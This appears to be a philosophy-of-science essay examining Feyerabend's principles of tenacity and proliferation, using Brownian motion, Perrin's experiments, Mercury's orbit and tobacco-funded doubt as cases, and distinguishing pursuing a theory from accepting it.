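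Musgrave (1976), in *Method or Madness?*, asked whether Lakatos's method could be rescued from Feyerabend's anarchism. Musgrave had been a student of Lakatos's, but disagreed with him about whether a theory of scientific method should advise working scientists. *Musgrave's "Appraisals and Advice"* (1978), a short discussion note, reports that Lakatos and his colleague John Worrall did not think it should, whereas Musgrave offered a deductive argument that it should. The note criticizes the argument's premises, though its author did not want to defend Lakatos's answer either. Musgrave later helped write the encyclopedia's article on Lakatos, which calls the 1976 paper an attempt at an answer and says the problem is still open.

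Part of the difficulty is that a programme's past record can guide future choices only if scientists assume that programmes which have predicted well are likely to go on doing so. Lakatos came close to asking for this assumption in 1974, when he urged Popper to accept that theories which have passed risky tests are more likely to be near the truth. The encyclopedia points out that his own method needs the same principle. With this assumption, a foundation could treat a programme's record as evidence about its prospects, though not as conclusive evidence. It could give most of its money to the programmes that have been predicting new facts and reserve a smaller amount for one that has not, particularly if a few inexpensive tests might change that assessment. Neither Feyerabend's objection nor the history of Prout's programme counts against this policy, but the foundation would still have to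 decide how much to reserve and for how long.

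## Whether some refuting evidence can be found only with a rival theory

People had watched Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, under microscopes since the 1820s. Feyerabend argued that they needed a rival theory to see that this motion broke a law of heat. If he was right, scientists who develop only the accepted theory may already have evidence against it that they can't recognize.

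### Brown's particles and the second law

The botanist Robert Brown studied the motion in 1827, using particles from pollen, suspended in water. At first he thought the particles were alive. Then he saw the same motion in powdered wood and nickel, and in specks in a drop of water that had been trapped inside quartz for millions of years.

The law in question is the second law of thermodynamics, which in its classical form rules out any process that turns heat from surroundings at a single temperature into work and leaves everything else unchanged. A ship, for example, cannot run its engines on the heat of the sea alone, even though the sea contains plenty of heat and using it would not create energy. Physicists call an engine that could do this a perpetual motion machine of the second kind.

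A Brownian particle looks like a very small machine of this kind. Suppose the water around it has the same temperature everywhere. Friction should turn the particle's energy into heat and bring it to rest, but the particle keeps moving, so something must keep supplying it with energy. If that energy comes from the water's heat, then heat is turning into motion without any difference in temperature. Sometimes a particle denser than water even rises, which takes work against gravity.

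The kinetic theory predicts this. In that theory, heat is the random motion of molecules. They hit the particle from all sides, and at any moment the blows on one side may be stronger, so the second law holds only on average. Microscopic particles break it all the time, but for larger objects the exceptions are so rare that nobody will ever see one. The French physicist Jean Perrin calculated that people would have to wait many billions of years for an even chance of seeing a one-kilogram brick on a rope rise by itself. Opponents of the theory, such as the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, thought that thermodynamics described heat well enough without invisible atoms. They also objected to the kinetic theory because it allowed exceptions to the second law at all.

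### Why Feyerabend thought a direct test was impossible

In his 1962 paper, Feyerabend asked what physicists would have needed to refute the second law without using the kinetic theory. They would have had to measure the exact path of a Brownian particle to calculate how its energy changed and how much energy it used pushing through the fluid. They would also have had to measure the heat flowing in the fluid, to show that the fluid lost as much energy as the particle gained. He thought experimenters could make neither measurement.

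The heat is the harder of the two to measure. At room temperature, a particle's average energy of motion along one direction is about 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Removing that much heat from a cubic millimetre of water would cool it by about half a billionth of a billionth of a degree. Sirtes and Oberheim's *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies* quotes the Polish physicist Marian von Smoluchowski, who in 1912 considered the natural fluctuations of energy in a whole cubic centimetre of water. He called it "totally hopeless" to confirm even these by measuring heat.

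Feyerabend allowed that a much larger fluctuation might one day move a measurable amount of heat. But such a fluctuation would be so rare that nobody could repeat the observation, and physicists would reasonably suspect a mistake. He concluded that a direct refutation would never have taken place. The actual refutation came through the kinetic theory. Einstein used it to predict how the particles should move, and Perrin then tested the prediction.

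### What Einstein calculated

Before Einstein, many scientists doubted that molecules could cause Brownian motion. The botanist Karl Nägeli objected that random blows would cancel out, so the molecules would have to act together to move a particle any distance. Mayo (1996), in *The Experimental Basis from Which to Test Hypotheses*, explains Nägeli's mistake by comparing the particle to a gambler who wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a fair coin. The average result is zero, but after 100 tosses the gambler will typically be about ten dollars ahead or behind, and after 10,000 tosses about a hundred. The effects of the blows add up in the same way, so the typical distance a particle moves grows with the square root of the time.

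In 1905 Einstein derived a formula for this distance. Let x be how far a particle has moved along one line, in either direction, after a time t. Then:

mean of x² = 2Dt, where D = kT/(6πηa)

D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly particles spread out. T is the temperature above absolute zero, η is the viscosity of the liquid, a is the particle's radius, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. According to the formula, particles spread faster in warmer, thinner liquids, and small particles spread faster than large ones.

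Einstein's example was a particle one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, in water at 17°C. The temperature is then 290 degrees above absolute zero, and he took the viscosity to be 0.00135 pascal-seconds. This gives:

D = (1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 290) / (6π × 0.00135 × 0.5 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻¹³ square metres per second

After one second the mean of x² is about 0.63 square micrometres, so the typical distance, which is its square root, is about 0.8 micrometres. After a minute the typical distance is about 6 micrometres. With the modern figure for the viscosity of water, the distances are closer to 0.9 and 7 micrometres.

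The formula also explained why earlier experimenters had gone wrong. They had tried to measure a particle's speed by dividing the distance it moved by the time it took. In Einstein's example, this gives 0.8 micrometres a second if the experimenter looks once a second, but only 0.1 if they look once a minute. Neither figure is the real speed, because the particle changes direction too often for anyone to follow. *Brownian motion at short time scales* (Li and Raizen, 2012) puts the typical speed of a glass bead of this size in water at about 2 millimetres a second along one direction. The bead's velocity stops being correlated with its earlier value within about a ten-millionth of a second.

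In 1900 Felix Exner measured speeds almost a thousand times smaller than the kinetic theory predicted. The discrepancy came from a mistake about what to measure, though it looked like evidence against the theory. A physicist who gave up the theory because of it would have dropped the better theory, and this risk is one of Feyerabend's reasons for tenacity.

### Perrin's measurements

Perrin tested the formula between 1908 and 1911. He needed grains of nearly equal size, which he made from gamboge, a yellow material prepared from dried plant latex. He rubbed the gamboge under water and repeatedly separated the grains in a centrifuge. After several months, he had obtained a few tenths of a gram of suitable grains from a kilogram of gamboge.

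In one experiment, Perrin used a record of grains' positions every 30 seconds, which gave him 500 movements. He redrew them on paper as if they had all started from the same point, and divided the area around that point into nine rings. If the motion was completely random, he could calculate how many movements should end in each ring, as one might for shots at a target. Mayo reproduces his results:

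| Ring, from the centre outwards | Calculated | Found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 34 |
| 2 | 83 | 78 |
| 3 | 107 | 106 |
| 4 | 105 | 103 |
| 5 | 75 | 75 |
| 6 | 50 | 49 |
| 7 | 27 | 30 |
| 8 | 14 | 17 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |

The differences are no larger than chance would usually produce. Perrin also relied on the fact that neighbouring particles move independently. If currents in the water or vibrations of the table caused the motion, particles close together would tend to move in the same direction.

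Perrin then used the distances to calculate Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance (18 grams of water, for example). Physicists had already estimated it at about 7 × 10²³ from the behaviour of gases. He varied the conditions as much as he could. The heaviest grains had about 15,000 times the mass of the lightest, and one liquid was 125 times as viscous as another, but the results all lay between 5.5 and 8 × 10²³. He reported 6.9 × 10²³, which is somewhat higher than the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³, but it is hard to see why such different experiments would agree so well if the theory were badly wrong.

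Perrin rejected one estimate even though it was close to the predicted value, because he noticed that the edge of the container had been slowing the grains.

These results helped to win over opponents of atoms. According to Achinstein's *Atom's Empirical Eve*, Ostwald had changed his mind by 1908 because of experiments on Brownian motion and cathode rays. Duhem rejected atoms until he died in 1916. Van Fraassen (2008) thinks that philosophers have distorted Perrin's work by presenting it as a proof that atoms exist. Even without that proof, Brownian motion would threaten the second law, as long as its energy comes from the heat of the liquid.

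### Whether Gouy had already refuted the law

Laymon (1977), in *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts*, denied that physicists had needed a rival theory. He agreed that they could not get the right description of Brownian motion directly from what they saw. But he argued that they could justify, without relying on another theory, a description that directly contradicted thermodynamics, and that nobody at the time had thought otherwise.

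Laymon relied on experiments that the French physicist Louis-Georges Gouy published from 1888 onwards. Gouy varied the conditions that might be causing the motion and found that they made no difference. The particles moved just as much at night in the country as on a table in town shaken by passing vehicles. Grains of the same size moved equally whatever they were made of. Particles that other observers had kept on slides for as long as twenty years were still moving. Gouy excluded every other source of energy he could think of and concluded that the energy came from the heat of the liquid, which contradicted the second law. He did not have to measure any heat to reach this conclusion.

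Couvalis (1988), in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion*, replied that the particles might have been drawing on some form of energy that neither Gouy nor anyone else had discovered. This was a reasonable worry in 1888. Physicists discovered X-rays in 1895 and radioactivity in 1896, and radioactive materials give off heat from a source that no one had suspected. Couvalis concluded that physicists had not refuted the second law before they confirmed the predictions of the kinetic theory, and he thought they could not have done so without confirming remarkable predictions of some rival.

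Couvalis's objection to Gouy is good, but it applies to Perrin too. An unknown source of energy could in principle have produced Perrin's results, though it would have been a strange coincidence if it had moved the grains by the distances Einstein predicted, in liquids of very different viscosity. Couvalis has therefore shown that Gouy's evidence was weaker than Perrin's, but not that evidence always needs a rival theory to be strong enough.

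Mayo thinks Perrin's most important result was a small one, that the movements were completely irregular, and she is less interested in the contest between the two large theories. Perrin could test for irregularity with the ordinary mathematics of chance, whether or not he accepted Einstein's theory. The irregularity was enough to show that the second law has exceptions, because experimenters had already excluded so many outside causes. Mayo also says that physicists could have found the mistake in the speed measurements without Einstein. In 1854 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, explained a similar error about telegraph cables. The time a signal takes to travel along a cable grows with the square of the distance, so experimenters who used cables of different lengths reported very different speeds for electricity.

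This shows that physicists could have avoided the mistake, though nobody did before Einstein. Mayo herself quotes the historian Stephen Brush, who thought there was hardly a better example of experiments failing because no theory guided them. On Mayo's account, a hypothesis passes a severe test only if it would very probably have done badly in the test had it been false. *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* objects that scientists can apply this definition only if they know all the alternative hypotheses in advance. If so, Perrin did need alternatives, but they could be modest ones, such as a current in the water, that he could think of without a new theory of heat.

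Sirtes and Oberheim answer Laymon by pointing out that Gouy was a convinced atomist who used models like those of Maxwell's kinetic theory. He saw the conflict with the second law sixty years after Brown's work, once Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann had developed kinetic theory. He convinced only people who already believed in atoms. Even after his experiments, the most widely accepted explanation was that small currents in the liquid moved the particles. Sirtes and Oberheim conclude that Gouy's work supports Feyerabend, since Gouy needed a rival theory to see what Brownian motion meant.

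The sixty years are less impressive than they seem, because physicists formulated the second law only around 1850, more than twenty years after Brown's observations. Gouy's belief in atoms is also inconclusive. It may explain why he thought of the argument, but someone who did not believe in atoms could have checked each step. The fact that such people remained unconvinced is stronger evidence.

Both sides quote a lecture that the French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave in St. Louis in 1904. Mayo quotes his remark that we can see heat turning into motion, contrary to the second law. Sirtes and Oberheim quote his warning that "as yet nothing proves" that the old principles will not survive. The two remarks are consistent if Poincaré regarded Brownian motion as an anomaly but not yet as a refutation. On that reading, Gouy had made the anomaly plain without Einstein's formula, but it took Einstein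 and Perrin to turn it into a refutation.

### Measuring the speed after all

In 1907 Einstein wrote that nobody would be able to observe the true speed of a Brownian particle, at least one too small for an ordinary microscope. A group led by the American physicist Mark Raizen measured the speed of a larger one in 2010. They used laser beams to hold a glass bead in air, where a particle keeps its velocity longer than it does in water. Li and Raizen report that the bead, which was 3 micrometres across, kept its velocity for about 48 millionths of a second, and that the group could measure it every 5 millionths. The bead's average energy agreed with the kinetic theory.

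The measurement is harder in water, because a bead of the same size loses its velocity about 60 times sooner there than in air. The group succeeded in water and acetone in 2014 (Kheifets, Simha and colleagues, *Observation of Brownian Motion in Liquids at Short Times*). The energy again fitted the theory, once they had allowed for the liquid that the bead pushes around as it moves. *Observation of super-ballistic Brownian motion in liquid* (Boynewicz, Thumann and Raizen, 2026) examines how far particles travel when they start with particular velocities.

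Science in the Classroom's *Experiments Einstein could only dream of* says that the 2010 measurement proved Einstein wrong. That is a little unfair, since he had limited his claim to smaller particles. The measurements are stronger evidence against Feyerabend's argument, because he had said that experimenters could not follow the particle's motion closely enough. This half of the problem now seems to have been a limit of the instruments of the time.

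None of these experiments measured the other half of what Feyerabend required, the tiny amounts of heat that the surrounding fluid gained and lost. A defender of the classical law could also point out that the laser holding the bead is an outside source of energy. The experimenters would then have to show that the laser was not driving the motion, much as Gouy had to exclude light and vibrations, though they would have far better data than he did.

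### Three claims about rivals

People who agree with Feyerabend about Brownian motion may accept any of three claims. The strongest is that a rival theory is logically necessary, so no evidence could refute a theory of this kind without one. A weaker claim is that a rival is practically necessary, because scientists at a given time have no other way to get the evidence. The weakest is that a rival makes a known anomaly stronger evidence against the theory.

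The claim of logical necessity is very doubtful. Nothing in logic prevents an observation from contradicting the second law, even if scientists need auxiliary assumptions to draw a prediction from it. Feyerabend himself described what a direct refutation would look like and said it was out of reach "for empirical reasons". Kline (1988), in *On the Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis*, thinks the more general view that scientists must judge theories in competition with one another is false, and notes that its supporters have hardly ever given a sustained argument for it.

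Practical necessity is much more plausible, but it depends on the date. In 1890 physicists could measure neither the heat nor the speed, so they had no direct test. Their microscopes were good enough to measure the distances that Perrin later used, but physicists learned only from Einstein's theory that these were the right thing to measure. Somebody might have worked this out with only the mathematics of chance, as Mayo's argument implies, so a rival theory was probably the easiest way to the evidence but perhaps not the only one.

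Bayes's rule, which gives the effect that a piece of evidence should have on someone's degree of belief, makes the weakest claim precise. Suppose that scientists give a theory T a probability of 0.9, and that a certain result has a probability of only 0.1 if T is true. There is one rival, R, with a probability of 0.1, and if R is true the result has a probability of 0.9. After scientists observe the result, the probability of T should be:

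(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5

Belief in T falls from 0.9 to 0.5 because R makes the result likely. If nobody had invented R, the remaining 0.1 would stand for the possibility that some unknown theory is true, and nobody could say how likely that theory would make the result. If scientists guessed 0.1, the same as under T, their belief in T would stay at 0.9. The result would be just as surprising, but it would give them no reason to prefer another theory. This is roughly what happened with Mercury's orbit before Einstein.

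The calculation also shows why a rival made up to fit the result should have less effect. Anyone can invent a theory that makes a known fact probable, but scientists have little other reason to believe it. If they give it a probability of 0.01 and T a probability of 0.99, the same result lowers T only to about 0.92. The kinetic theory deserved a higher probability than 0.01, since it had already explained much about gases. Einstein also later recalled that he had predicted the motion of suspended particles without knowing that people had been observing it for decades.

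Laymon accepted something like the weakest claim. He thought Feyerabend was wrong about Brownian motion, but he allowed that a successful rival gives scientists more reason to trust the description of an experiment that counts against the old theory. Mayo would object to using Bayes's rule here, because she thinks scientists can learn from an experiment without assigning degrees of belief to every possible alternative. But she could agree that physicists took Brownian motion more seriously once they had Einstein's prediction to test.

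Feyerabend's attack on Kuhn needed more than the weakest claim, that rivals make known anomalies count for more. If that is all rivals do, scientists can wait until they have worrying anomalies before looking for a rival, which is close to what Kuhn advised. Practical necessity gives them a reason to start earlier, because without a rival they might not notice the anomalies that should worry them. Sirtes and Oberheim say that a single case of this is enough to show that Kuhn was wrong. That would refute the claim that important anomalies always come from work within one paradigm. But it would not show how often scientists miss evidence for lack of a rival, and they need some idea of that to decide how much effort rivals deserve.

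### Achinstein's criticism of proliferation

The American philosopher Peter Achinstein questioned whether proliferation is good advice in an essay, *Is It a Good Thing?* (2000), and in an anthology on scientific method. Brandon reports in *Science Rules*, a review of the anthology, that Achinstein first tried to work out which sensible positions Feyerabend's advice might cover. There are several, and telling scientists to keep an open mind about alternatives demands much less than telling them to spend years developing theories that contradict what they have good reason to believe.

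Feyerabend had questioned Newton's rule that scientists need not worry about other hypotheses until they find phenomena that do not fit the accepted theory. Achinstein also defended this rule, which covers only theories inferred from the phenomena by careful induction.

Newton's rule works well when scientists can recognize a phenomenon that does not fit. Brownian motion is a difficult case for the rule because most people who saw the particles move did not realize that the motion had anything to do with the second law. But Maxwell and Boltzmann developed the kinetic theory to explain properties of gases, such as pressure and diffusion, and not to have an alternative to a successful law. A defender of Newton's rule could say that useful rivals often appear this way, while scientists work on other problems, so nobody has to recommend inventing them.

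In the anthology, Achinstein also gives a different account of Feyerabend's other famous example, the stone that falls from a tower. He argues that people should expect to see the stone fall straight down whether or not the Earth moves, and that the two theories explain this differently. If so, the observation never counted against Copernicus, and there was no hidden assumption for a rival theory to expose. But people could expect to see this on a moving Earth only if they already accepted the new theory of motion that Galileo had to supply.

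### What evidence would settle it

Historians could test the claim that a rival theory is necessary in practice by looking for physicists who did not believe in atoms but accepted before 1905 that Gouy had refuted the second law. Sirtes and Oberheim say that Gouy convinced only atomists. If they are right, this supports Feyerabend, although the others may have had enough evidence and stubbornly resisted it. A few clear exceptions would suggest that good experiments could have been enough without a rival theory.

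It would also help to know whether anyone had measured how far the particles moved over different times before Einstein suggested it. An experimenter who found by trial and error that the average distance grows with the square root of the time, and then showed how it depends on temperature, would have established much of Perrin's result without a rival theory of heat.

To test the weakest claim, historians need cases in which scientists changed their minds about an old observation when a rival theory appeared but the data stayed the same. Brownian motion is not a very good case, because Perrin published his measurements within a few years of Einstein's theory, and either could have changed people's minds. Mercury's orbit is better, since the observations had hardly changed in the decades before Einstein explained them.

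## Whether the two principles together permit anything

Scientists have a reason to develop some rival theories even if these only occasionally reveal evidence that they would otherwise miss. Feyerabend's two principles seem to allow much more. The principle of tenacity lets a scientist keep a theory that the facts contradict, and the principle of proliferation lets a scientist introduce one that contradicts what everybody else believes. If scientists never have to drop a theory and can always add another, it is hard to think of anything they could do that would break either principle, and even an astrologer could appeal to both.

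In 1970 Feyerabend could have answered that he had told scientists to keep only the most promising theory. But he gave no rule for deciding which of two theories is more promising, and he later doubted that anyone could. In the third edition of *Against Method*, Feyerabend (1993) compares scientists to architects, whom people can judge only by whether the finished building stands. He concludes that there is "no special way of weighing scientific promises". If he is right, an astrologer can call astrology promising and nobody can show that it isn't.

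His examples make the charge look worse. He imagines scientists who keep the account of creation in Genesis, develop it, and use it to measure the success of the theory of evolution. He writes that they may have to supplement evolution or replace it with an improved version of Genesis. In the first edition, as Lloyd notes, he even suggested borrowing ideas from "the ramblings of madmen".

### What Feyerabend meant by "anything goes"

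Feyerabend denied that "anything goes" was a principle he held, although the slogan seems to concede the charge. In his preface, he explains that he wrote the book as a letter to Lakatos, who loved to embarrass serious opponents with jokes, and that he sometimes wrote ironically himself. He describes the slogan as "the terrified exclamation of a rationalist who takes a closer look at history". Some readers understandably missed the irony, because in the first chapter he writes, with no obvious sign of it, that "anything goes" is the only principle people can defend in all circumstances.

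Eric Oberheim takes the denial seriously and reads the slogan as a reduction to absurdity. Suppose a philosopher wants rules of method that scientists never have to break to make progress. A rule that theories must agree with established facts would have excluded Copernicus's theory, and a rule that new theories must agree with accepted ones would have excluded Newton's. Even a rule against self-contradiction fails, because mathematicians got good results from early, contradictory forms of the calculus. The philosopher has to keep weakening the rules until they forbid nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls what remains a "useless suggestion", and Oberheim thinks Feyerabend meant it to be useless.

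If every rule has exceptions, so do tenacity and proliferation. Feyerabend seems to have accepted this. When he first wrote the book, he said a time might come to defend the rules of reason to the exclusion of everything else, but he did not think it had come yet. He changed his mind in a footnote to the third edition, where he said that people should now give reason more weight because of developments in American education and in philosophy, though the need might soon pass.

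Other philosophers find a more constructive view behind the slogan. Farrell's *Feyerabend and Pluralism* (2003) credits Feyerabend with systematic positive ideas, and Shaw's *A Pluralism Worth Having* (2018) argues that tenacity and proliferation together form a logic of pursuit. This makes the charge that they permit anything less alarming, because permission to pursue any theory does not entitle someone to believe it, teach it as established, or treat patients with it.

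Feyerabend's critics often call him a relativist, meaning someone who thinks beliefs are true only for a particular person or group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first endorsed relativism explicitly in the mid-1970s and defended it in books published in 1978 and 1987, but by 1991 he was increasingly unhappy with it. In the third edition of *Against Method* he denies being a relativist of this kind, and Lloyd thinks he never was one. *Relativism, a Case Study* points out that some of his main claims are mild by the standards of many modern philosophers of science, including the claim that science needs competing ideas to make progress.

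John Preston, who originally wrote the encyclopedia's article, objects there that nobody would deny some of what Feyerabend called relativism, such as the claim that people can profit from studying views they reject. In other places Feyerabend does take a relativist position, but he fails to show why anyone must accept it. Relativism would also make the two principles rather pointless. Feyerabend wanted rivals mainly because they help scientists find mistakes, but if every theory is true for the people who hold it, a rival cannot show that they are mistaken.

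### Laudan, Worrall and Stove

The American philosopher Larry Laudan thought that rules of method could survive Feyerabend's historical examples. He treated such a rule as advice about how to reach a goal, and considered it good advice if following it had led to the goal more often than the alternatives had. A doctor's rule can have exceptions and still save more patients than any other rule the doctor knows. To discredit a rule by this standard, historians would have to count the people who broke it and failed, most of whom nobody remembers, as well as those who succeeded by breaking it, as Galileo did.

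Laudan's reply works against any argument that infers "anything goes" directly from historical exceptions, because such an argument depends on the assumption that a rule with exceptions is worthless. The reply would also let scientists use tenacity and proliferation as advice that often works, though someone would have to find out how often.

Feyerabend argued in 1962 that if scientists reduced a set of rival theories to one, the remaining theory would lose much of its empirical content, meaning the observations it rules out. John Worrall, Lakatos's colleague, replied in 1978 that a theory and its auxiliary assumptions rule out the same observations whether or not anybody has thought of a rival. A rival may still lead people to look for an observation they would otherwise have ignored.

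Worrall seems right about the logic, though physicists may still have needed the kinetic theory in practice to understand Brownian motion. His point also affects Feyerabend's example of Genesis. If a rival automatically added content to the accepted theory, any rival would help, even an absurd one. On Worrall's view, a rival helps only if it leads somebody to a test they would not otherwise have thought of.

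The Australian philosopher David Stove was much more hostile. In *Popper and After* (1982) he grouped Feyerabend with Popper, Kuhn and Lakatos as irrationalists who shared one bad assumption, that an argument gives no reason to believe its conclusion unless its premises guarantee it. No number of observations can guarantee that a general theory is true, so anyone who makes this assumption has to conclude that observations never give us a reason to believe one theory over another, and then anything goes. Stove thought that observations can make a theory probable without proving it. He also complained that these philosophers kept using words like "knowledge" and "discovery" while removing the implication that what people know is true.

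Stove's criticism works against Feyerabend's argument that two theories which fit the same observations deserve equal treatment. One may still be far more probable, for example because somebody made up the other to match the data. The criticism works less well against proliferation as advice about which theories to pursue. Scientists can have a good reason to work on an improbable theory if they would learn a lot from finding it true.

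### Cranks and respectable thinkers

Feyerabend wrote in a 1964 essay, "Realism and Instrumentalism", that a crank and a respectable thinker may hold the same view but differ in the research they do after adopting it. Cranks are content to defend the view in its original form. They will not test it on cases that seem to favour their opponents, or even admit that there is a problem. Respectable thinkers know the difficulties and work on them. Feyerabend's example was somebody who wants to give Aristotle another chance. If this person only repeats that Aristotle was right, nobody else needs to take an interest. But if they develop a new theory of motion and try to apply it to modern physics and astronomy, other scientists should be grateful for an unusual idea.

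This distinction helps answer a question the British philosopher Mary Hesse asked in 1967. If any metaphysics will do, she wrote, why not go back and criticize modern science from the standpoint of Aristotle, or of Voodoo? Feyerabend answered that Copernicus had done something similar. The idea of a moving Earth was ancient, and Ptolemy had called it entirely ridiculous, but Copernicus used it to work out the motions of the planets. Scientists can even take ideas from cranks, as Feyerabend recommends in *Against Method*, without becoming cranks themselves. But Copernicus is only one success, and Feyerabend does not indicate how many revived theories fail.

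The Austrian physicist Felix Ehrenhaft, whom Feyerabend assisted in 1949, is a harder case. From 1910 Ehrenhaft reported electric charges smaller than the electron's, which the American physicist Robert Millikan took to be the smallest there is. Ehrenhaft measured many tiny metal particles and used Millikan's published measurements to argue against him. Other physicists suspected that Ehrenhaft had misjudged the size or density of his particles, and most had lost interest by the end of the 1920s. He kept defending his results, and in the 1940s he also claimed to have found isolated magnetic poles, but physicists have confirmed neither claim.

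By Feyerabend's test, Ehrenhaft was a respectable thinker in 1910. He did new experiments, knew the objections, and took on the measurements that seemed to favour his opponent. His status in 1945 is less clear, because he was still experimenting but had convinced almost nobody that he had dealt with the old objections. Applying the test requires judging how good his answers were, and physicists on opposite sides would probably disagree about that.

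The test also lets in people who turn out to be wrong. This is to be expected, since physicists were still arguing about the smallest charge when Ehrenhaft started. But it keeps some people out, such as anyone who read about Ehrenhaft's small charges, believed in them, and did nothing further.

### What rivals cost

Letting someone think of a rival theory uses no resources, but developing it takes time and money that could go to something else. Feyerabend has an imaginary defender of the consistency condition complain that alternatives hinder progress by "absorbing time and manpower". Feyerabend replies that some facts come to light only with the help of a rival, which justifies developing some rivals. But his argument that the same observations support every theory within the margin of error produces far too many of them. In Newton's law, gravity weakens with the distance raised to the power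 of 2. Replacing the 2 with 2.00000001 gives one rival, and replacing it with 2.00000002 gives another. Nobody could investigate all such rivals, and hardly any would be worth investigating.

One of them was. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested a power of about 2.00000016, because it would account for the excess motion in Mercury's orbit. If the power is 2 + d, where d is very small, the point where a planet comes closest to the Sun moves forward by about 180 × d degrees on each orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is:

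180 × 0.00000016 × 415 ≈ 0.012 degrees, or about 43 arcseconds

This is the modern figure for the excess. Hall had chosen the number to fit Mercury, but the same law applied to every other orbit, so astronomers could test it without building anything. Within about ten years Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled it out.

Peirce would have approved of spending time on Hall's idea. He thought that scientists should often start with a hypothesis that takes little time or money to test, even an unlikely one, to get it out of the way. Shaw draws on Peirce to set economic limits on both tenacity and proliferation. Under these limits, an unlikely theory that can be tested only with an expensive instrument may have to wait, and a troubled theory may become too expensive to keep developing. The limits exclude a great deal, but neither of Feyerabend's principles implies them, so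 scientists have to add them. How to divide the money among the remaining theories is a further problem.

### Manufactured dissent

Some people have reasons for wanting scientists to disagree that are unrelated to finding mistakes. Pomona College Magazine (2019) quotes a tobacco executive's 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product". The executive considered doubt the best way to compete with the facts the public had already heard. By then the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was very strong, and the tobacco companies gained from every year people believed experts were still divided.

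Feyerabend's principles seem to offer little protection against misuse. A tobacco company could have appealed to tenacity when it refused to accept the evidence that smoking was harmful, and to proliferation each time it paid a scientist to disagree. Feyerabend also encouraged people to distrust agreement among experts.

But the principle of proliferation recommends theories, and doubt is not a theory. The statistician Ronald Fisher did offer a theory in the 1950s, and it was definite enough for other people to test. He suggested that some people inherit a tendency both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, in which case smoking might not cause the disease. Studies at the time typically found that smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues showed that if an inherited trait explained the whole difference, it would have to be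 at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody knew of such a trait. Answering Fisher strengthened the case against smoking, even though he was a paid consultant to tobacco manufacturers.

*Counterfeit scientific controversies in science policy contexts* argues that policymakers need to distinguish genuine disagreements between experts from counterfeit ones, and that they can. Fisher's example suggests that finding out who paid the experts is not enough. Feyerabend's distinction between cranks and respectable thinkers is more useful because it directs attention to how dissenters respond to objections. A company that responds to every result by asking for more research, and never commits to another explanation, is behaving like a crank.

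However, the distinction has a serious gap. From 1954 the American tobacco industry paid for a large amount of real research, some of it on other possible causes of cancer, and many of the scientists involved were respectable. Anyone who examined them one at a time would have found little wrong. The industry deceived people through the questions it chose to fund and the way it used the answers in public.

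Feyerabend became more cautious about such matters. In the preface to the third edition, he warns that "increased liberalism in the definition of 'fact' can have grave repercussions", and cites a book by Peter Huber about bad scientific testimony in American courts. Neither of his principles requires a government to wait until scientists have no rival theories left. A government could have acted on the evidence about smoking in 1959 while Fisher went on looking for his inherited trait.

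### What the principles rule out

In his most permissive passages, Feyerabend writes that scientists can never leave any view out of account. This principle forbids individual scientists almost nothing, but it does forbid people in power from eliminating a theory. Feyerabend thought governments may sometimes have to force a science to admit rival theories, and his example was the Chinese campaign of the 1950s to revive traditional medicine. He admitted that such interference can go wrong, as it did with Lysenko. The Chinese campaign left Western medicine in use alongside traditional medicine, whereas Lysenko's supporters drove geneticists out of their jobs. Someone who believes in proliferation can therefore accept the Chinese campaign but has to object to what Lysenko's supporters did.

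The 1970 version looks stricter, because under it scientists should move to a more promising theory when there is one. By that rule, a physicist working on gravity in 1920 should have left Newton's theory for Einstein's. But the principle of proliferation also lets some physicists go on developing Newton's theory, now as a rival to the accepted one. Together, then, the two principles allow a single scientist either choice. They restrict a whole field much more, because they rule out putting everyone to work on one theory, rejecting new theories only because they contradict accepted ones, and dropping a promising theory as soon as it fails a test.

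To restrict individuals as well, one has to add the 1964 distinction. Feyerabend kept part of it in a footnote to *Against Method*, where he insists that alternatives should be "set against each other" and not isolated. People may then take up any theory they like, but they have to develop it, compare it with its rivals, and deal with the objections. Ehrenhaft and Fisher each met these conditions for at least part of their careers, but the executive who sold doubt did not. An astrologer appealing to both principles would have to make definite predictions, check whether they did better than those of people who ignore the stars, and try to explain the failures.

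## When persistence is rational and when it is dogmatic

A scientist can work on a theory for years without believing it, so continuing despite strong evidence against it doesn't necessarily mean ignoring that evidence. Many philosophers now treat whether to believe a theory and whether to work on it as separate questions. Evidence should decide the first, while the second also depends on what the work might lead to.

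### Believing, accepting and pursuing a theory

In 1977, Laudan separated two contexts in which scientists judge theories, as Šešelja explains in *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach to Methodology*. In the context of acceptance, they decide whether to treat a theory as if it were true. In the context of pursuit, they decide whether to explore it, often long before it is good enough to accept. Accepting a theory is not quite the same as believing it. An engineer who designs a bridge with Newton's mechanics treats it as true for that purpose, while knowing that Einstein's theory is more accurate.

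One of Laudan's examples is John Dalton's atomic theory. At first it had many anomalies and solved fewer problems than the leading theory of chemical reactions. But it predicted that substances combine in fixed ratios, which the leading theory did not. Laudan concluded that it is always rational to pursue a theory that is progressing faster than its rivals, even if it has solved fewer problems so far. Šešelja objects that only one theory at a time can be the fastest, so the rule never recommends more than one, even when several deserve work.

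Kuhn wrote that scientists who take up a new paradigm early must often defy the evidence, and that "a decision of that kind can only be made on faith". Šešelja thinks Kuhn conflated pursuing a theory with accepting it. Early supporters would need faith to accept the theory, but to pursue it they need only some reason to expect that the work will be fruitful.

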